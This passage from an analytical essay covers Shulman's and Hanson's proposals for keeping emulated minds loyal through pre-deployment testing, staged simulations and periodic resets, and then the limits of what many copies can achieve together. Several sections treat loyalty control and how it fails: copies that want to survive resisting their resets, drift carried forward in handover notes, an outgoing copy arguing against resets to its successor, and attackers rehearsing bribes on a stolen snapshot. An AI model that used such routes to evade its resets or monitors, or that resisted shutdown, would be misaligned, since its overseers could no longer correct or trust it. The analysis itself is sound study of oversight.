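Shulman proposes preventing changes of loyalty by not giving copies enough time to change. The method has four steps:

1. The operator takes a snapshot of an emulation that seems trustworthy.
2. Testers start many copies from it and examine them with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software.
3. If the copies pass, the operator starts as many working copies as it needs from the same snapshot.
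4. After each copy has worked for a short time, the operator deletes it and puts a fresh copy in its place.

The test results apply to the working copies because all the copies start with exactly the same motives. Employers cannot test people this way. A candidate for a bank job can behave well at the interview and later steal from the vault, but testers could put a thousand copies of an emulated candidate in simulated vaults and count how many stole. Hanson expects ems to agree to such simulations, which they could not tell from reality. An em in a strange situation would then suspect a test and behave especially well, even if the situation was real.

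Resets only prevent loyalties from changing. A copy that wants above all to go on living will still want this after every reset, and it has more reason to resist than it would in an ordinary job because it will be replaced in an hour. Shulman therefore relies on emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and calls a group of related emulations like this a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony. The tests would have to confirm that the emulations are willing to sacrifice themselves, and the resets would preserve that willingness.

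Shorter shifts should reduce disloyalty, but how much depends on how disloyalty arises. Suppose a police force has a billion copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of turning disloyal and staying so until its reset. About a thousand copies turn every day however often they are reset, but more frequent resets end their disloyalty sooner. On average, about 500 copies are disloyal at any given time with daily resets, compared with about 182,000 with yearly resets. If disloyalty instead builds up from many small grievances, a daily reset would prevent nearly all of it.

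A government could use resetting to staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies that never drifted from their original views. Shulman imagines as many as one such copy for every other resident, which would allow very detailed surveillance. The copies could keep anyone from building weapons of mass destruction and could defend a liberal constitution. Shulman acknowledges that they could also make a dictatorship permanent, since the guards would never become disillusioned.

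Shulman also proposes using resets to help enforce treaties. Suppose two countries that distrust each other agree not to develop some dangerous technology, and each government consists of copies of a different person. They could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. All members would see the same sensor feeds, and each could raise an alarm independently. Their messages would have to be public and too short to hide a coded message. The operators would also regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, to keep them from carrying the other country's military secrets home. Here the main purpose of the resets is to erase knowledge, and keeping the inspectors loyal is a secondary benefit.

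Shulman thinks these teams could eventually join many superorganisms into a "singleton", one worldwide authority. This might prevent a ruinous competition in which clans felt forced to make risky changes to their own minds to survive. It would also raise the danger of one authority with bad values controlling everything. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Ordinary people would be horrified by a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but lose 90% of their own side to retaliation. Shulman argues that a superorganism would see such a loss as no worse than routine deletion, because it could soon replace the lost members.

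### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a clan restricted to short-lived copies of a single version would innovate much less. Workers who stay in different jobs adapt to them and find better ways of doing things, but short-lived copies end before they can adapt. Letting them live longer would bring back the problem of merging what they learn.

Hanson warns that without a way to merge its long-lived copies, the clan would have to settle for the best all-rounder among them. Suppose one copy scores 90 at debugging and 40 at negotiating, a second scores 40 and 90, and a third scores 70 at both. A clan that kept only one would choose the third, which has the best average, and score 70 at both tasks instead of the 90 it could get by keeping both specialists.

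Hanson also suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would have drawbacks. Genes and culture have been shaping people for life in loyal teams for a very long time, and people are already good at it. If minds could easily be more loyal without drawbacks, they probably would be by now. Pushing them further towards perfect teamwork might therefore make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

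According to Hanson, Shulman's proposal rests on the assumption that a mind's values are like a small file, easy to keep identical throughout a large system. He thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As copies adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He points out that loyalty has usually been stronger within a family or firm than across a nation or species. Copies that share values may also fail to coordinate, as when two copies that both want a bridge finished each order the same steel.

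Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the cooperation of a superorganism with less effort. Farmers have long had to live on what their own land produced, without needing to be devoted to each other. An em could agree before the fork that each copy will start with a certain amount of money, and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. There would still be some selection for ems who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need. Every clan would need property rights anyway to protect itself from theft by other clans, so applying them among its own members would take little extra effort.

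In a note at the end of the post, Hanson concedes that if copies of one intensively trained em filled a whole range of jobs, they would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He sees no reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

### Where resets would be worth their cost

Shulman's method does not limit a clan to one version, the case in which Hanson's objection about innovation is strong. The operator could keep one approved snapshot for debugging and another for negotiating, and let a few long-lived copies look for improvements. It would have to test each new snapshot, because a year of negotiating may have changed the engineer's loyalties as well as its skills. Suppose the tests take 100,000 hours of running time. If a million copies each work an eight-hour shift, testing adds about 1% to the total running time. With a thousand copies, it adds 100 hours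 per shift. Resets would therefore suit guards, clerks and others who do the same work in enormous numbers, while specialists in small fields would need some other arrangement.

Contracts are a cheaper way to run an ordinary business, but they depend on courts and police, whose own loyalty must be secured some other way. Shulman's proposal is most useful for securing that loyalty. It is also useful between hostile countries, which have no common court. Contracts also do little to deter a copy with an hour left to live, because a fine would come too late and prison would lengthen its life. The law could hold the whole clan liable for a member's crimes, as Hanson expects, but this would deter only copies that care about their clan.

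The evidence does not show how far loyalty could spread. Hanson's examples from nature and history are real, but none of those families, firms or nations could copy its most loyal member a billion times or undo a member's change of loyalty. Shulman offers only an argument, though it is a good one for modest uses such as a police force. Extending it to a single world authority is much more speculative, because rival clans would also have to agree.

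### What a reset leaves in place

Resetting a copy restores any flaws in the snapshot. Shulman does not discuss this problem, but it follows from the method. If ten unrelated guards each have a 1% chance of accepting a certain bribe, the chance that all ten accept is one in 10²⁰. If the guards are fresh copies facing the same offer, that chance could be close to 1%, because if one accepts, the others probably will too.

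Resets could even help an attacker, because a guard reset to an earlier snapshot would not remember last week's trick and could fall for it again. Someone who stole the snapshot could try thousands of stories on it in private and use the most convincing one on the whole force. The testers would have found the weakness only if they had happened to try a similar one. Mixing copies of different people in every team, as Shulman proposes for treaty inspections, would reduce the risk.

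Notes could also bring back the changes that a reset removes, although this too is an inference. A freshly reset police officer has to know what happened yesterday, so the outgoing copy writes a report. If that copy has come to dislike a neighbourhood, the report will probably make the residents sound worse than they are. The next copy reads it, expects trouble, and writes a slightly harsher report.

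Suppose each work shift changes a copy's attitude by one unit, and its notes pass on a fraction a of its accumulated change to the next copy. Over many shifts, the total change approaches 1/(1 − a) units. Without notes it stays at one unit, with a = 0.5 it approaches two, and with a = 0.9 it approaches ten. If a = 1, the change grows without limit, as it would without resets. Restricting notes to standard forms would lower a but would also leave out useful information. An outgoing copy that had decided resets were wrong could put its best argument in the notes, for a reader who thinks almost exactly as it did that morning.

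Learning plain facts can be enough to make a copy's loyalties drift. If the police discover that the government has been murdering its opponents, an accurate report of the murders could turn each new shift against the government. To keep the force loyal, the government would have to hide the facts as well as reset the officers.

The opposite problem arises if the copies stay the same while the person they serve changes. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay about emulations that act for the person they came from, predicts that an emulation will drift away from its original unless someone takes countermeasures. It would have to keep studying the original to understand her goals. Resets would stop the emulation's drift but not the original's. After twenty years of resets, a sixty-year-old original might have many assistants still working toward what she wanted at forty.

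## How much a population of copies can achieve together

Suppose a clan keeps a thousand copies of the engineer at work, all rested and loyal. Whether it matters that they cannot merge depends on what the clan wants from them. It might want as much work as possible, a quick solution to one problem, an accurate joint judgement, or an insight that requires one mind to hold several bodies of knowledge. Total output rises with nearly every added copy, but the gains for the other three goals level off, each for a different reason.

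In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing system, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third kind as at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees can gather more fruit than one, but they still won't learn algebra. Adding copies of an engineer clearly moves a clan towards collective superintelligence, but it is much less clear that more copies could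 ever produce quality superintelligence.

### Total output

A thousand copies who each audit a different company do about a thousand times as much auditing as one. Each relies mainly on what it knew when it was copied, so it hardly matters that they cannot merge what they learn afterward. Some will discover the same trick separately, but this slows the work only a little.

The number of copies depends mostly on hardware. Sotala notes that making another copy is profitable until the wage it can earn falls to the cost of running it. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks, largely because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. He thinks innovation would still matter greatly, but less than it does in our economy, because more of the growth would come from adding inputs. If he is right, a society of ems could become enormously productive without sharing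 memories.

### Joint judgement

Suppose the clan must decide how many years an old bridge will last, and averages its copies' estimates. One copy's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate, but an error that all the copies share does not cancel. Let s² be the variance of one copy's error, and let r be the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average of n estimates has an error variance of

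s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

whereas the average of m unrelated estimates has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal shows that n copies are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges of the same individual accuracy. As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. If r is 0.3, a thousand copies are worth about 3.3 independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 copies | Worth of 1,000 copies | Limit |
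|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

Divergence makes copies more useful for second opinions. Two copies whose errors correlate at 0.3 are as informative as about 1.5 independent judges, which is more than a thousand copies whose errors correlate at 0.8. For this purpose, a clan would do better to send two copies into different careers than to start another thousand from a recent snapshot.

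Nobody knows what r would be for copies of a person, but people who guess twice give some idea. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos about the number of objects in a large plastic champagne glass. Many visitors guessed more than once. Depending on the sample and the time between guesses, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging those of 1.4 to 2.5 different people. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 if they made them at the same moment and about 0.5 if several weeks had passed. Two copies that had spent those weeks in different jobs might differ more, since they would have learned different things as well as forgotten some.

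Experts may repeat themselves even more. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging a beginner's own guesses improved accuracy. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, people gave such consistent answers that averaging their own guesses no longer helped, although averaging across people still did. Fresh copies of an experienced engineer would probably agree almost perfectly, so the clan would learn very little from their agreement.

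Even AI models that are not copies of each other can make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so copies that all reason the same way may also share many errors.

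Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested something closer to a fork by training two judges from the same model with only the random seed different. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

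These figures measure how much independent information a panel holds, not how often its majority is right. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges was worth only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each of its members. A clan should therefore not replace its best engineer with a varied group of mediocre ones, but it could mix copies of several excellent people. If ten such people's errors correlate at 0.2, one copy of each is worth 3.6 independent judges, slightly more than a thousand copies of one person whose errors correlate at 0.3. Hanson expects em teams to be diverse in their sources of information and styles of thinking.

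The limit matters much less when someone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so anyone who could recognise the right answer could have reached that score. Voting did worse because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If a thousand copies of an engineer look for a proof or a working program, only one has to succeed, because a computer can verify the result. But if they have to decide whether to trust a new supplier, they may not learn the right answer for years.

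### Speed on one problem

Some work has to happen in order, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Sotala applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to digital minds. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose the engineer needs 1,000 hours to design a bridge, and 950 hours of that work can be divided among copies. A thousand copies finish the divisible part in just under an hour but still need 50 hours for the rest, so they take about 51 hours, almost 20 times as fast as the engineer alone. A hundred copies would already be about 17 times as fast, and no number of copies could be more than 20 times as fast.

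This cap applies only if the job stays the same size. Sotala cites a reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people usually use extra processors to tackle larger problems, and that the divisible part of the work grows while the sequential part stays about the same. In 1,000 hours, a thousand copies could complete a project with 50 hours of sequential work and 950,000 hours of divisible work. The clan would not get its bridge much sooner, but the bridge would be much better because the copies could test their design against far more combinations of wind, traffic and corrosion than one engineer could.

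Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it leaves out the time that workers spend coordinating. If each copy on the project adds six minutes to it, n copies need

50 + 950/n + 0.1n

hours. The quickest team has about 97 copies and takes 69 hours. Ten copies take 146 hours and a thousand take 151, so the thousand are slower than the ten. The six minutes are invented, but any cost that rises steadily with the number of workers eventually outweighs the gain from dividing the work. Recent copies would need less time to explain things to each other, which would make the best team larger without removing the limit.

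### Knowledge that has to meet in one mind

In Sotala and Valpola's example, an economist and a physicist each lack half of what they would need to notice a link between their fields. This problem grows with the number of fields. If knowledge divides into 1,000 fields, there are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs of fields. A copy that masters five fields knows both fields in ten of those pairs, so a thousand such copies cover at most 10,000 pairs, or about 2% of the total.

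About 50,000 copies, each with five carefully chosen fields, could in principle cover every pair of fields, and that is a small clan by Hanson's standards. Covering every set of three would take at least 16.6 million copies. If an insight needs six fields at once, no single copy with five fields can have it, however many copies there are. Raising the number of fields each copy knows is much more effective than adding copies. A copy with ten fields covers 45 pairs, 4.5 times as many as a copy with five.

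A clan would probably find more than 2% of the useful insights, since most pairs of fields probably have little to offer each other and the clan would start with the promising ones. Specialists who suspect a link can also ask each other, so the calculation applies only to discoveries that nobody suspects until one copy knows both fields, and it is hard to say how common those are. The clan owes its variety of fields to divergence, since copies that had never separated would all know the same five.

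### What merging would change

Merging would help most with combining knowledge from different fields. If the thousand copies could merge without loss, they would become one engineer who knew up to 1,000 fields and could notice any connection among them. In practice, one brain might not be able to hold that much knowledge, and merged AI models usually lose some accuracy.

Even a mind with enough room might struggle to use what it held. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) compares teams of AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own) with a single agent that has a library of skills. The single agent performed almost as well as the teams, with less text and less delay, until its library grew past a certain size. It then became worse at choosing the right skill, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse. Sorting the skills into groups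 helped. An engineer who had merged with a hundred negotiators, each with a slightly different way of handling suppliers, might have similar trouble choosing among their methods.

For one urgent problem, merging would save much of the time that copies spend briefing each other, but it would not shorten the 50 hours of bridge design work that have to be done in order.

Merging could even make the copies' joint judgement worse. A merged engineer would know about every bridge that any copy had inspected, which would help. But if the original engineer underestimated rust, every copy would too, and so would the merged mind. Merging every evening would also keep the copies nearly identical, with r close to 1. A clan that could merge would therefore have a reason to keep some copies separate, just as organisations keep their auditors independent of their accountants.

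### Running one mind faster

An operator can avoid splitting the learning among copies by running one engineer a thousand times as fast, for roughly the price of a thousand copies at human speed. The fast engineer would finish the 1,000-hour bridge design in one hour, compared with 51 hours for the thousand copies. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task or communicate among members. In a line that organism.earth reprints, Bostrom imagines an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Hanson suggests that a very fast emulation might spend its whole subjective lifetime building one software system.

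The main obstacle is the loss of flexibility that Hanson expects after a few subjective centuries. At a thousand times human speed, 200 subjective years pass in 73 days. The same hardware could instead run a thousand copies for the same time, giving 200 years of experience in total but only a fifth of a year to each copy. If a field takes five years to master, the fast engineer could learn 40 fields and so know both fields in 780 different pairs. Covering every pair among 1,000 fields would take at least 641 such minds, compared with about 50,000 minds that knew five fields each.

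More hardware does not raise this limit. At a million times human speed, a copy would reach 200 years of experience in less than two hours, and the operator would have to start again from a younger snapshot. Over a year, the same hardware would produce a million years of experience, divided among 5,000 copies that could not merge. Speed therefore postpones the problem of separate learning, perhaps long enough for most purposes. Hanson's figure is a guess based on how complex systems age in general. If minds stayed flexible for 2,000 years, one copy could accumulate ten times as much experience, provided its brain had room.

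Speed also helps little when the work depends on slow physical processes. Engineers commonly test concrete after letting it harden for 28 days, which is about 77 years to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. The operator could pause an emulated engineer during the wait, but the concrete would harden no sooner. Adding copies would not shorten the wait either, although a large group could prepare many different samples at once.

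A lone fast mind also has nobody to catch its mistakes. *Superintelligence 5* grants that groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but replies that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. The casino guesses suggest this would work only up to a point. At a thousand times human speed, five weeks pass in 50 minutes, so the engineer could return to a question with a fairly fresh mind within an hour. Yet guesses the same person made weeks apart still correlated at about 0.5, and even an unlimited number of them was worth no more than the guesses of two or three people.

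Combining the two approaches would make sense for most large projects. A few fast engineers could do the sequential part, and many slower copies could run the tests and review the results. Hanson likewise expects managers and programmers to run faster than other workers.

### What human research teams show

Human researchers cannot merge what they learn either, so each must learn what is already known separately. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists then need to work in teams. In data on inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all increased over time.

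An emulated clan would need to do less training than human science does. Human science has to train every new researcher from the beginning, but a clan could copy its best-trained engineer, so it would have to train someone to the frontier only once per field. The copies would know no more than that engineer did, though, so the pressure to specialise would remain.

Larger teams also seem to do a different kind of research. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it was based on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. Most of this difference also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams,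 although part of the reason could be that people form large teams for projects whose direction is already clear. A clan could divide a thousand copies into 300 small teams instead of forming one large one, but teams that all started from the same snapshot might well have the same ideas.

Output per researcher has fallen as research has expanded. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling only because the number of researchers grew quickly. A clan could add researchers far faster than any university, so it could sustain this kind of progress for a while.

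Readers of *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about the cause of such declines. One counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so the total hardly grew. This reader blamed limited attention, since scientists in a field can read only so many papers, however many the field produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist said the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfect sheets and attaching wires at exact positions.

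The count was never published, and a list of famous advances can include only so many from any period. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts for copies. If attention is the bottleneck, merging could help a great deal, because one mind would hold knowledge now scattered across thousands of papers. If the easy discoveries are gone, a merged mind would face the same difficult experiments as everyone else. The graphene example is more concrete than anything the readers offered for the attention explanation, and it suggests that at least part of the decline would remain even if copies could merge.

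### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same total amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step limits the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. On web browsing, teams whose members talked among themselves scored 9.2% higher.

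This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts, with an additional penalty for communication. Kim and colleagues explain that a team has to compress what each agent knows into messages, and that sharing a fixed budget leaves each agent less room to think. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes also spread more in teams whose members worked independently than in teams where a coordinator checked the results. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold may not hold in every case. The formula did pick the best structure in 87% of the cases they had held back for testing.

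Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight, each made up of copies of one language model. The copies, each with its own invented personality and expertise, discussed a question for three rounds, and then the first copy gave the answer. Small models did worse in teams. Larger models usually improved as the team grew and then declined. On abstract algebra, for example, one model scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight, even though they kept the length of the text constant. But they asked only 17 questions in each subject, three times each, so the fall from four copies to eight was a difference of four answers out of 51. The models also dated from 2024, and newer ones might work together better.

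The language model copies in these experiments all kept the same fixed weights, so none built up long-term expertise of its own, whereas two emulated engineers would have been learning separately for months. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how copies divide one task than about what specialists who had long since diverged could do together.

### Whether many copies would amount to superintelligence

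Organisations already do things that no individual could. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence but count as superintelligent only in a limited sense, since Bostrom reserves the term for groups much more powerful than any today. A clan of a billion excellent engineers, running at a thousand times human speed, could plausibly meet that standard if it also included copies of people from other professions. The limits above don't prevent this, because the definition is about performance across many domains, not what any member understands.

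The best argument that copies could achieve a great deal without merging what they learn comes from human history. Ngo (2020, *AGIs as collectives*) points out that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from chimpanzees. Millions of people did it together, by passing on what they had learned over many generations. Humans got from stone tools to spacecraft without being able to merge their minds.

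Ngo also gives a reason to think that adding more minds cannot make up for the limits of each one. He expects that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because evolution or training shapes the parts of one brain to work as a unit. Nobody has tested this, and simply adding neurons to an emulation might not produce such a brain. But his view fits the calculation about fields of knowledge. If some ideas need more knowledge than any one member can hold at once, a clan of ordinary minds might never have them.

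Bostrom adds that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be wiser (organism.earth). That seems especially true of a clan of copies, which could have the output of a billion engineers but the judgement of only a few on a question where they all shared the same blind spot.

The strongest reply to the cap is that the copies could change. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". A clan could use its numbers and speed to study the brain until it understood how to merge copies. It could also build AI programs that share what they learn, like the billion synchronised programs in the passage that AI Impacts reprints. Hanson's extrapolation from earlier eras suggests that the age of em might last only a year or two, but an em running at a thousand times human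 speed would have one or two thousand subjective years to work on the problem.

How persuasive this is depends on what kind of work building a successor requires. A clan could probably do much of it well, since researchers could divide up experiments on emulated tissue and check many of the results. If the work also required one person to understand neuroscience, computing and the mathematics of learning deeply, the clan could train a fast engineer in all three. The project would be impossible for the clan only if it required one person to learn more than a lifetime allows, and nobody knows whether merging minds requires that.

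Hanson assumes that other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems arrive, which would leave a long period in which copies did most of the work. This assumption now looks doubtful, because AI programs already do a good deal of skilled work while emulation has only reached the fly. Programs that pool what they learn may therefore exist before the first emulated engineer, and a clan of copies would have to compete with them from the start.
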